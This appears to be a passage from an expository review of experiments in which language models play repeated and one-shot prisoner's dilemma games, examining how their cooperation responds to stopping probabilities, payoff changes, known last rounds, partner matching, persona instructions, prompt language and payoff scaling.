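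Testing whether a model stops cooperating when cooperation is no longer sustainable requires a stopping probability above one half. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran such a test in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entering language models in tournaments with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. The continuation probabilities are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so only the last is below the threshold of one half.

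Most tournaments began with two copies of each model and two copies of each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for a total of 24 players. After every phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The prompt included the stopping probability, the match history, and instructions for the model to maximise its total score and give a reason before each move. The table shows the cooperation rates in per cent.

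| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.9 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25 per cent | 0.75 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75 per cent | 0.25 | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating once the condition failed. The number of its copies rose from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third of five phases. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash had also cooperated less at 25 per cent than at 10 (47.3 compared with 63.1 per cent). GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rate barely changed (80.2 and 80.9 per cent).

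Short matches may explain much of GPT-4o mini's seemingly perverse rise to 95.7 per cent cooperation. Matches averaged 1.33 rounds, so most decisions were opening moves, and a model that opened by cooperating had few chances to retaliate. The rate still counts against the model, because a points-maximiser should have defected on the opening move. The change between the 10 and 25 per cent conditions is more informative, because their longer matches allow a fairer comparison. After exploiting a partner, GPT-4o mini returned to cooperation 33 per cent of the time in the longer games and 56 per cent in the shorter ones, while Gemini's rate fell from 20 to 13 per cent.

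The models' written reasons fit this difference. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 of the 148 sampled explanations on which the classifiers agreed. GPT-4o mini did so in three of ten. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance of ending but didn't use it to compare the two choices, and cooperated because this "could foster trust".

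One of Gemini's rare acts of cooperation in that tournament followed an arithmetic mistake. It calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33 and argued for cooperation on that basis. Four expected rounds would mean a continuation probability of 0.75, which would have made cooperation defensible. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning shapes the move. One reply can't establish that, but an explanation added afterwards would be unlikely to contain a wrong number that happens to support the unusual choice.

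Each tournament also ran only once, with small models that their makers have since replaced. Cooperation rates depend on the surviving opponents, which changed from phase to phase. These limits probably do not explain a fall from 77 to 2 per cent.

### Raising the cost of cooperation

The threshold also rises when defecting becomes more attractive. Pal and colleagues set R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, and tried every whole number x from 0 to 10. Cooperating then costs a player x points and gives the other player 10, whatever the other does. The condition for grim trigger becomes

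1 − w ≥ (10 + x − 10)/(10 + x − x) = x/10.

At x = 1, cooperation can survive if the chance of another round is at least 10 per cent. At x = 9, the chance must be at least 90 per cent, which means an expected length of at least ten rounds. The prompt again used the phrase "several rounds". The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 50 trials.

| Model | First round, x = 1 | x = 5 | x = 9 | After D, D, x = 1 | x = 5 | x = 9 |
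|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 40 | 5 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 48 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 37 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 43 | 19 |

Gemini reacted most strongly and was the only model to defect often in the opening round of a real dilemma. GPT-5 again adjusted how readily it forgave. Its cooperation after exploiting a partner fell from 32 trials at x = 1 to 11 at x = 9, roughly in step with its cooperation after mutual defection. GPT-4o also became less forgiving, but almost all of the change came between x = 1 and x = 2, when its cooperation after mutual defection dropped from 47 trials to 5. Llama's response to being exploited followed no sensible pattern, with cooperation in 43 trials at x = 1, 5 at x = 5 and 17 at x = 9.

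Claude's play didn't change between x = 0 and x = 9. It punishes a defection for one round, so a constant defector averages (T + P)/2, or 5 + x points per round, compared with 10 for a cooperator. In an endless game, defecting against Claude therefore earns more than cooperating once x exceeds 5. At x = 9 the defector would average 14 points, while Claude would alternate between 0 and 9 and average 4.5, half of what it would get by defecting in every round.

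At x = 10, the game is no longer a dilemma, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 10. A cooperator earns at most 10 in a round and a defector at least 10, and grim trigger could sustain cooperation only in a game that never ends. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, while Gemini did so in 14 and GPT-5 in 8. Claude changed one of its answers for the first time, defecting after every round of mutual defection.

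T and P rise together in this sweep, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the temptation. A model that defects more at x = 9 might be responding to the larger payoff for exploiting a cooperator, the better outcome when both defect, or the larger loss from being exploited. Changing only T would show how much the temptation matters.

### A known last round

So far, no player could be sure which round was the last. If both players know that there are exactly ten rounds, neither can be punished later for defecting in round ten. Defecting is therefore the dominant action in that round, as in a one-shot game, and a player can work this out without predicting what the other will do.

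Backward induction extends the argument to earlier rounds, where beliefs about the partner do matter. Suppose both players plan to follow grim trigger for the first nine rounds of a ten-round game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If your partner would cooperate in round ten, you earn 32 by defecting only in round ten and 30 by starting in round nine. If you expect your partner to defect in round ten, waiting until then earns 28 and starting in round nine still earns 30. The argument for defecting in round nine therefore depends on your partner understanding round ten. The argument for round eight depends on your partner expecting you to understand round nine, and so on back to round one. If both players follow this reasoning all the way back, they defect in all ten rounds and earn 10 points each.

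Pal and colleagues had every pair of their five models play one ten-round game, including games between copies of the same model. When the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as "10 rounds", GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last in each of its five games, while the other four models always cooperated. GPT-5 beat each of them 32 to 27, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 28 each.

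GPT-5 therefore took the dominant action where one existed but didn't defect any earlier. This was a mistake only against a copy of itself, and the prompt didn't identify the opponent. Against the other four models, defecting in round nine would have earned at most 30, so GPT-5's play was better than full backward induction.

The other four models are much harder to defend. Pal and colleagues stress that last-round defection is the best choice under any belief about the opponent, and Claude and GPT-4o find the dominant action in a one-shot game. The four models may not have connected round ten with the number of rounds given at the top of the prompt, or they may have continued a pattern of nine cooperative rounds. GPT-5's reasoning could help with either problem, but the comparison can't show this, because GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4o and was trained differently from all four. Later sections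 return to ten-round games, covering payoffs of different sizes and last-round play across 25 models.

### Fixed and random endings

A game of exactly four rounds and a game with a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round have the same expected length, but players have different reasons to cooperate in them. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used this contrast to compare six models with people. They copied the design of an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, which pairs fixed games of one, two and four rounds with randomly ending games that have continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The payoffs are T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. The threshold is therefore 35/65, or about 0.54, so a continuation probability of 0.5 is just below it and 0.75 is above it.

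The table shows cooperation rates in per cent. The row for people gives Dal Bó's results.

| Player | Exactly 1 round | Exactly 2 | Exactly 4 | Continuation 0 | Continuation 0.5 | Continuation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
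| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

People followed the theory fairly well. They cooperated more when the ending was random than when it was fixed, and more when the chance of continuing was 0.75 than when it was 0.5. They also correctly treated one fixed round and a zero chance of continuing as the same game.

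On average, the models cooperated about twice as often in the second of those two identical games, at 33.3 per cent compared with 16.2. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond too strongly to any wording about the future. But the two versions of Claude account for nearly all of the gap. Without them, the average is about 9 per cent in both games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the extreme case, cooperated every time when the prompt described a rule for continuing, even though the rule gave no chance of another round.

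The models also did not use the size of the continuation probability. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses the threshold, and people's cooperation rose by ten percentage points. Five of the six models cooperated less, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rose by less than one point. The four models other than the two Claudes cooperated slightly less with a 0.75 chance of continuing than in a fixed game of four rounds, though the prediction was that they would cooperate more.

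These figures are noisy because each model made only 32 decisions in each one-round treatment, so a single choice moves its rate by three percentage points. In longer games, the models also responded to partners from the other families, and a cooperative model that met o1 or DeepSeek-R1 had reason to retaliate. The prompt cast each model as an undergraduate in a research study, which may have led some of them to imitate students.

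It is hard to tell why o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost constantly. Their defection didn't vary with the length of the game, so it could be a fixed preference. But it could also be a response to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played in the same game and kept cooperating under random endings whatever its partners did. The best reply to such a player is to defect every time.

### Adding a goal to a repeated game

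Pal and colleagues added nine different sentences to their basic prompt, one at a time. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost unconditionally. The only exceptions came after mutual cooperation, when Gemini still cooperated in 12 of 50 trials and GPT-4o in 15. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and always continued it once it was established.

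The models that defected earned less. Pal and colleagues calculated what the resulting strategies would score against one another in a game of 100 expected rounds. Llama's grim trigger averaged 1.79 points per round, GPT-5's strategy 1.54, and those of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o 1.36 each. The three defectors reached 1.36 partly by exploiting GPT-5, which kept offering them cooperation.

The other sentences had the effects their wording suggests. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always. "Try to get more points than the other agent" did the same to four of them, while Llama again used grim trigger. Constant defection is a reasonable response to that instruction, because a constant defector never finishes behind its opponent, even if both end up with few points. "Think about winning" affected the same three models as the instruction to maximise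 points. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally; Llama still defected whenever the other player had exploited it.

"Play like a pro" contains no goal, but adding it also changed the models' strategies. The number of trials in which Claude cooperated after exploiting a partner fell from 50 to 5, and Llama switched to grim trigger. All the prompts included a general instruction to "follow specified goals", which may have given the added sentences more weight.

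### When the partners change

Punishment by the injured player works only if the two players meet again. Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play with a fixed partner to random matching, where each model met a randomly chosen partner every round and saw a record of that partner's recent play. They used all four of their social dilemmas, set the continuation probability at 0.8, and showed the models at most three previous rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, fixed partners can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least one half, and 0.8 is well above that. They also prove that players with changing partners can sustain cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue and the records are complete enough.

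They score each condition by the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players achieve. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round | 7 per cent |
| Repeated with the same partner | 59 per cent |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32 per cent |
| Changing partners, with the records of earlier partners too | 23 per cent |

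Results differed widely between the four games behind these averages, so the gap between the last two rows may not mean much. The drop from 59 per cent is more informative because the models' behaviour helps to explain it. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. A reputation for cooperating therefore brought no benefit, so players had no reason to build one. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against players who had just defected.

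Adding the records of earlier partners seems to have confused the models or given them more defections to react to. The records should have helped, because without them a model can't distinguish a player who defected out of greed from one who was punishing someone who deserved it.

Tewolde and colleagues also tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With a fixed partner, cooperation hardly changed. A player using grim trigger would also behave the same way at all three values, since each is above one half, so this result doesn't show that the models are indifferent to the future. With changing partners, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, which no incentive in the game explains.

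The 59 per cent cooperation rate for fixed partners is an average over a mixed group of models, including weak players such as GPT-4o. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, cooperation rose to 99 per cent. In the one-shot games, selecting for points had reduced cooperation.

### Incentive or habit

A one-shot game is the shortest possible game, so it can show whether a model's cooperation depends on repetition. Pal and colleagues removed every mention of rounds from their prompt and told the models that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each cooperated on the opening move in all 50 trials of the repeated game, but in none of the one-shot trials. Gemini's count fell from 41 to 8, while Llama cooperated in all 50 trials of both versions.

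Llama's cooperation therefore looks like a fixed preference, though it could be a preference for the letter L, which always stood for cooperation and always came first. Llama can't have preferred L in every situation, because it regularly chose R after the other player had defected, but it may have taken the first option when it had no history to react to. Swapping the letters would show whether it preferred cooperation or L.

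Claude defected in the one-shot game, so it has no unconditional preference for cooperating. The other results show that it ignored both the length of the game and the payoff it gave up by cooperating. The simplest explanation is that it follows a rule of cooperating in repeated games. GPT-4o seems to follow a similar rule but with harsher punishments, which would fit its high cooperation in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt left open whether the players would interact again. Such a rule works well in long games with moderate payoffs, which are also the games that most textbooks discuss, but it fails in the last round of a ten-round game and when x = 10.

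GPT-5 comes closer to responding to incentives. It became less forgiving as the game shortened and as the gain from defecting grew, almost never cooperated at x = 10, and defected in the known last round. It still opened with cooperation at x = 9, which is a good choice only if "several rounds" means ten or more.

The evidence is strongest for Gemini, because independent experiments on 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash found an effect in the same direction. They don't show that either model calculates the threshold. At w = 0.2, 2.5 Pro opened with defection in about half of its trials, although cooperating with a grim-trigger partner would have earned 15 points on average and defecting only 9. It also cooperated through all ten rounds when the prompt announced which round was last. A general tendency to defect more as the risk of an early end grows would produce both results, since a fixed ten-round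 game carries no such risk.

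## Multiplying every payoff by the same number

The experiments that varied how many points models gave up by cooperating changed the payoff structure, which gave models a reason to play differently. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number λ keeps the structure the same, so a player who wants only points should play the same way at every scale. *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the payoffs of one prisoner's dilemma by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000, and found that six recent models played differently at different scales. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of decisions at one scale and 91 per cent at another. Other models changed much less, and some moved in the opposite direction.

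### Why the scale should not matter

Let u(a, b) be a player's utility from action a when the other player chooses b, and let p(b) be the probability that the player gives to b. The expected utility of a is

U(a) = Σ p(b) u(a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the other player might do. After multiplying every utility by λ, the expected utility of a is

Σ p(b) λu(a, b) = λU(a).

Multiplying every payoff by a positive number λ doesn't change how the player ranks the actions, because λU(a) is greater than λU(a′) exactly when U(a) is greater than U(a′). Best replies therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, which consist of best replies. A dominant action also stays dominant.

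The same proof covers repeated games, where a and b are plans for the whole game and u is the total payoff over all rounds. That total is also multiplied by λ, so λ cancels out of the grim-trigger threshold: (λT − λR)/(λT − λP) = (T − R)/(T − P).

The proof assumes that the probabilities p(b) stay the same when the payoffs are scaled. A player who expects others to react to the scale could reasonably react too, except in a known last round, where defecting is dominant.

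The proof is also about multiplying utility, while an experimenter can only multiply the points in a prompt. The two are equivalent if the player values only points. Some departures from this assumption are harmless. For example, a player who values each extra point a little less than the one before still prefers more points to fewer, so the dominant action in a single round is the same at every scale.

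Multiplying every payoff by the same number also leaves the choice unchanged for a player who cares about the other player, as long as that concern is for the other player's points. Huynh and colleagues state their payoffs as penalties, which the player should minimise, and the table gives the player's own penalty.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2λ | 10λ |
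| **Defect** | 0 | 6λ |

Defecting lowers a player's penalty by 2λ against a cooperator and by 4λ against a defector, so it is dominant. This can change if the player also minds each point of its partner's penalty a fraction α as much as a point of its own. Cooperating with a cooperator adds 2λ to the player's penalty and takes 8λ off the partner's, so it is worthwhile if α is more than one quarter. Cooperating with a defector adds 4λ and takes off 6λ, so it is worthwhile if α is more than two thirds. Because λ cancels out of both conditions, a player who cares about its partner may cooperate more, but equally so at every scale.

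### A preference that does not grow with the stakes

The result fails if the player values something that λ doesn't multiply. Suppose a model's preference for cooperating is worth 3 points at every scale, perhaps because its training rewarded cooperative answers. In a single round, the model should cooperate whenever defecting would save it less than 3 points.

| Payoff scale (λ) | Saved by defecting on a cooperator | Saved by defecting on a defector | Better choice |
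|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Cooperate |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Do what the other player is expected to do |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | Defect |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | Defect |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating is better when 4λ < 3 (λ < 0.75), and defecting is better when 2λ > 3 (λ > 1.5). Cooperation should therefore fall as the stakes rise.

The size of the preference only changes where the player switches from cooperating to defecting. If the preference is worth k points, the switch happens between λ = k/4 and λ = k/2. Any k between 0.04 and 2,000 points would therefore take the player from full cooperation at λ = 0.01 to none at λ = 1,000.

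If a player cooperates out of carelessness, cooperation should also fall as the payoffs grow. A player who makes fewer mistakes when mistakes reduce its payoff more would choose almost at random at the smallest scales and defect almost every time at the largest. Neither carelessness nor a fixed preference for cooperating can explain why a model would cooperate more as the stakes rise.

A constant cooperation rate would not show that a model understands the game, because a model that ignores the payoffs would also play the same way at every scale.

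### Six models at ten scales

In each of Huynh and colleagues' games, two copies of one model play ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds in advance, tells the story of two suspects, and labels defection Option A and cooperation Option B. Huynh and colleagues multiply every payoff by 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000, and they run the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

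Each player also gets a persona instruction, which is "You are cooperative" for half of them and "You are selfish" for the other half. Players don't learn their partner's persona. Every cooperation rate in the study is therefore an average over both personas, which makes the rates a poor guide to how the models play without a persona.

The five main models made 200,000 decisions in 10,000 games. Huynh and colleagues also tested a sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same grid. They report it separately because Google offered it only as a preview, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the test on the same model. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent.

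| Model | At λ = 0.01 | Lowest rate | Highest rate | At λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.1 (λ = 0.25) | 45.2 (λ = 1) | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 43.8 (λ = 0.01) | 68.0 (λ = 5) | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 68.2 (λ = 1,000) | 87.2 (λ = 0.25) | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 39.9 (λ = 100) | 49.4 (λ = 0.1) | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 27.4 (λ = 0.01) | 91.0 (λ = 2) | 86.5 |
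| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 57.7 (λ = 1,000) | 64.8 (λ = 0.1) | 57.7 |

Grok rose from 27 per cent at λ = 0.01 to 82 per cent at λ = 0.25, then dropped to 63 per cent at λ = 0.5 and was at 65 per cent at λ = 100. GPT-5.4 Nano also rose between 0.01 and 0.25 and changed less after that. Qwen and Gemini 3.1 fell, as a fixed preference for cooperating predicts, but by less than ten points rather than to zero. Gemini 3.5 peaked partway through but fell overall. Claude finished almost exactly where it started.

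The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap. To allow for this, Huynh and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among matched games 10,000 times and measured the gap each time. About 0.2 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap as large as Claude's. For the other five models, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. They also repeated the Gemini 3.5 games at four scales, and the rates differed from the first run by at most 3.8 points. The gap across all ten scales was 19 points.

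The scale affected the opening move, when the players had no history to react to. Grok's cooperation on that move varied by 76 points across the scales, Gemini 3.5's by 37 and GPT-5.4 Nano's by 31. Chance inflates these figures more than those for the later rounds, because they come from a ninth as many decisions. Even so, an early defection followed by retaliation can't fully explain the effect of scale.

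Huynh and colleagues' models wrote almost nothing when answering, producing about 80,000 output tokens per model for 40,000 decisions, or two tokens per decision. Kundu and colleagues' models could reason in writing, which may explain why they showed no qualitative change when every payoff was multiplied by 3 or 10. Kundu and colleagues also used no persona instructions and tested no scale below 1, where most of the change in Huynh and colleagues' data occurs. In that data, none of the six models' rates differs by more than seven points between λ = 1 and λ = 10. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows what a reasoning model would do with payoffs of 0.02 and 0.06.

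### An average that describes no model

Across the five main models, average cooperation rises from 47.7 per cent at λ = 0.01 to 60.2 per cent at λ = 1,000. Almost all of the increase comes from Grok, so it is not good evidence that language models in general cooperate more when more is at stake. Without Grok, the average rises only from 52.8 to 53.7 per cent, because falls in Gemini 3.5 and Qwen cancel out GPT-5.4 Nano's rise.

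The five models' curves often move in opposite directions, and six of the ten pairs are negatively correlated across the scales. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok have similar curves (a correlation of 0.85), while Qwen's is negatively correlated with both (−0.72 and −0.71). These opposite movements partly cancel in the average, which varies by 15 points over the ten scales, while the individual models vary by 25 points on average. Running more games would measure the average more precisely, but the average would not describe any model better.

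Huynh and colleagues also broke down the sources of variation in cooperation across all 250 combinations of model, language and payoff scale. Scale alone accounts for 5.8 per cent of the variation, and differences in how each model responds to scale account for 17.9 per cent. Without Grok, the first figure falls to 0.9 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance in that analysis. A separate analysis of individual games still detects an overall effect of scale without Grok, because it includes thousands of games, enough to detect a small effect.

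Earlier versions of the study drew a more general conclusion. Huynh and colleagues released the first in January 2026, having tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at λ = 0.1, 1 and 10. Constant defection fell by about half as λ rose, although Mistral Large barely changed. A revision added three small open-weight models and concluded that language models become more cooperative as stakes grow. In its results, however, cooperation was highest at λ = 1 and 10 and partly fell back at 100 and 1,000.

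The revision suggested that models defect less at high stakes because defecting then hurts the partner more. That can't be the full reason, since the defector's own gain grows in the same proportion, so a player who weighs that gain against the partner's loss makes the same decision at every scale. The latest version, which tests newer models at ten scales, no longer claims that cooperation generally rises with the stakes.

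### Cooperative and selfish instructions

All five main models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative if every payoff in the prompt was 1 or less, which is the case only at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. The gap was wide for four of them and smaller for GPT-5.4 Nano. From λ = 0.25 upwards, Gemini 3.5 and Claude cooperated more when told they were cooperative. The next table compares the scales on either side of that change. Its cooperation rates, in per cent, are calculated from the published averages and gaps between the two personas.

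| Model | Cooperative persona, λ = 0.1 | Selfish persona, λ = 0.1 | Cooperative persona, λ = 0.25 | Selfish persona, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 49.1 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.5 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.3 | 95.5 | 5.0 | 86.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.6 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 34.7 | 94.1 | 30.1 |

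Claude's average cooperation rate is nearly the same at both scales (37.9 and 37.1 per cent), but the two personas' rates are almost exactly swapped. The small gap between its highest and lowest averages therefore understates how strongly it responds to the scale. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.5's "selfish" players choose the cooperative option 98 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1.

At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Across all ten scales, Qwen cooperated in 7.2 per cent of decisions when told it was cooperative and 79.8 per cent when told it was selfish. Huynh and colleagues think the story may be the cause, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. That would explain why the cooperative characters defected, but it explains less well why the selfish ones cooperated, because a selfish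 suspect also gets a lighter sentence by defecting.

The payoffs suggest that some models may instead have mistaken the penalties for rewards. At λ = 1, this mistake would produce the following game.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Choose B** | 10 | 2 |

If these numbers are rewards, Option B earns more against either choice, but both players earn more if both choose A than if both choose B. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two options have swapped roles. A selfish player would choose B and a cooperative player would choose A, which is what Qwen did. Much of what the study counts as Qwen's cooperation could then be attempted defection.

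Grok fits this explanation less well, since at λ = 2 it chose B about 83 per cent of the time even when told it was cooperative. It is also unclear why Claude and Gemini 3.5 would make the mistake only with small numbers, though a penalty of 0.06 is unusual in a story about prison.

Huynh and colleagues confirmed that the recorded choices and penalties match the intended game, but they point out that this doesn't test whether the models understood it. An experimenter could help check understanding by asking each model before play which outcome is best for it, as de Melo and colleagues did with a comprehension quiz, or by running the same game with the payoffs written as gains.

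### The same game in five languages

Changing the language of the prompt often changed how a model responded to the scale. Each entry below gives the cooperation rate, in per cent, at λ = 0.01 and then at λ = 1,000. Each rate is based on 40 games.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 → 46 | 65 → 40 | 17 → 23 | 53 → 56 | 35 → 36 |
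| GPT-5.4 Nano | 45 → 76 | 75 → 74 | 49 → 63 | 24 → 65 | 25 → 49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94 → 60 | 91 → 61 | 72 → 73 | 69 → 73 | 70 → 74 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47 → 46 | 41 → 33 | 52 → 42 | 48 → 47 | 50 → 38 |
| Grok 4.20 | 14 → 100 | 46 → 100 | 26 → 98 | 39 → 66 | 12 → 69 |

In English, Gemini 3.5 cooperates far less at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest, but in Arabic it cooperates slightly more. Claude's average across languages is flat, although its cooperation rises in English and falls sharply in French. Only Grok's cooperation changes substantially in the same direction in every language.

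Comparing cooperation levels across languages is riskier, because the translations are not equivalent. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A model that takes this goal literally plays the game with the swapped roles. Huynh and colleagues took the prompts from FAIRGAME, a framework for testing language models in games, and kept the error so that their data would match the published protocol.

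They therefore treat the five prompts as five different stimuli and don't attribute differences in level to language alone. The wording stays the same within a language, so the error doesn't undermine the comparison between scales in Arabic or Chinese. The error could still affect how strongly a model responds to the scale, for example if a contradictory goal confuses it more when the numbers are small.

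The differences remain without those two languages. At λ = 1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86 per cent of decisions in English, 55 per cent in French and 50 per cent in Vietnamese. But translations also differ in phrasing, and separating its effect from that of the language would require several independent translations into each language. The earlier versions of the study attributed such differences to cultural associations in the training text, which one translation per language can't establish.

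The effect of language also varies too much between models to support a ranking of languages. At λ = 1, Chinese produced Claude's highest cooperation rate and Grok's lowest. Language alone accounts for 1.5 per cent of the variation, while differences in how models respond to language account for 17 per cent. In another experiment, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents followed strategies written in English, French or Hindi. The strategies spread and mutated over 100 generations, and cooperation survived in all three languages.

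### What ten moves reveal about a strategy

A cooperation rate doesn't show what rule a model follows, so Huynh and colleagues also labelled each player's sequence of ten moves with one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay-lose-shift. A program first checked whether the moves fitted any of the four exactly. If several fitted, or none did, a small neural network trained on simulated players chose the label.

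The labels for the two conditional strategies are mostly guesses. No rule fitted the moves exactly in 95 per cent of the cases labelled tit-for-tat and 97 per cent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. The labels for the other two strategies have firmer support, but no rule fitted exactly in 64 per cent of the cases labelled always defect and 40 per cent of those labelled always cooperate. Some sequences of moves also fit more than one strategy. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit all four strategies except always defect.

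The network was 98.5 per cent accurate on simulated players who rarely made mistakes, but only 81 per cent accurate on those who made the wrong move a fifth of the time. Claude and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from even the closest rule in about two rounds out of ten, which is around the highest error rate the researchers tested. A change in the share of tit-for-tat labels therefore reflects which rule the play most resembles, and doesn't show that a model adopted tit-for-tat.

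Exact matches are better evidence because they don't depend on the network. In four of the five main models, the share of players whose moves fitted exactly one rule fell as the scale rose. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000, it fell from 77 to 42 per cent for Qwen, from 53 to 16 for Grok, from 31 to 16 for Gemini 3.5 and from 20 to 4 for Claude. GPT-5.4 Nano showed no clear trend, and for Gemini 3.1 the share rose from 17 to 27 per cent.

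In all six models, a player's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did, though only narrowly for Claude. Qwen was about 75 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it had cooperated in the previous round, and about 10 points less likely if its partner had. A reciprocating player would be more likely to cooperate after its partner did. Part of the apparent habit of repeating moves may come from the persona instruction, which stays the same for all ten rounds and favours the same option throughout.

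### A population that copies success

Huynh and colleagues compare the models with a simulated population in which higher stakes do favour defection. Its 100 members each follow one of the four strategies and occasionally copy another member. If switching would gain a member Δ points per round at λ = 1, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + exp(−βλΔ)),

where β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly payoffs affect imitation. If the other strategy earns 4 points more, the probability of copying it is 50.1 per cent at λ = 0.01, 59.9 per cent at λ = 1 and 98.2 per cent at λ = 10.

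This doesn't contradict the proof that scale is irrelevant, because members of the population imitate with some randomness instead of choosing best replies. That randomness doesn't grow with the payoffs, so it outweighs small payoff differences, while large ones decide which strategy wins. In a standard model without this randomness, called the replicator equation, multiplying the payoffs makes the population change faster but doesn't alter the path it follows or where it ends up.

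If the members make the wrong move 5 per cent of the time, constant defection accounts for 27 per cent of the population in the long run at λ = 0.01, 61 per cent at λ = 1 and 97 per cent at λ = 10. Defectors gain because each accidental defection can set off retaliation among players who would otherwise cooperate, and because cooperative strategies keep giving defectors chances to exploit them. Constant defection was more common at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 combinations of population size, error rate and β that the researchers tested. With no errors, its share can fall before it rises as λ increases, because tit-for-tat then loses to a defector only in the first round.

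By contrast, the share of players labelled as constant defectors fell across the five main models, from 44 per cent at λ = 0.01 to 28 per cent at λ = 1,000. This average is again misleading, because the share fell from 67 to 9 per cent for Grok and from 46 to 18 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, but rose slightly for Claude, Gemini 3.5 and Qwen.

The latest version calls the contrast a descriptive comparison between two different things. This is a better reading than the revised version's, which treated the contrast as a failed prediction of evolutionary theory. The simulation describes how strategies spread through a population whose members copy successful ones. Claude and Grok don't copy anyone between games, so the theory doesn't predict how either should respond to a larger number in a prompt.

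### Four explanations

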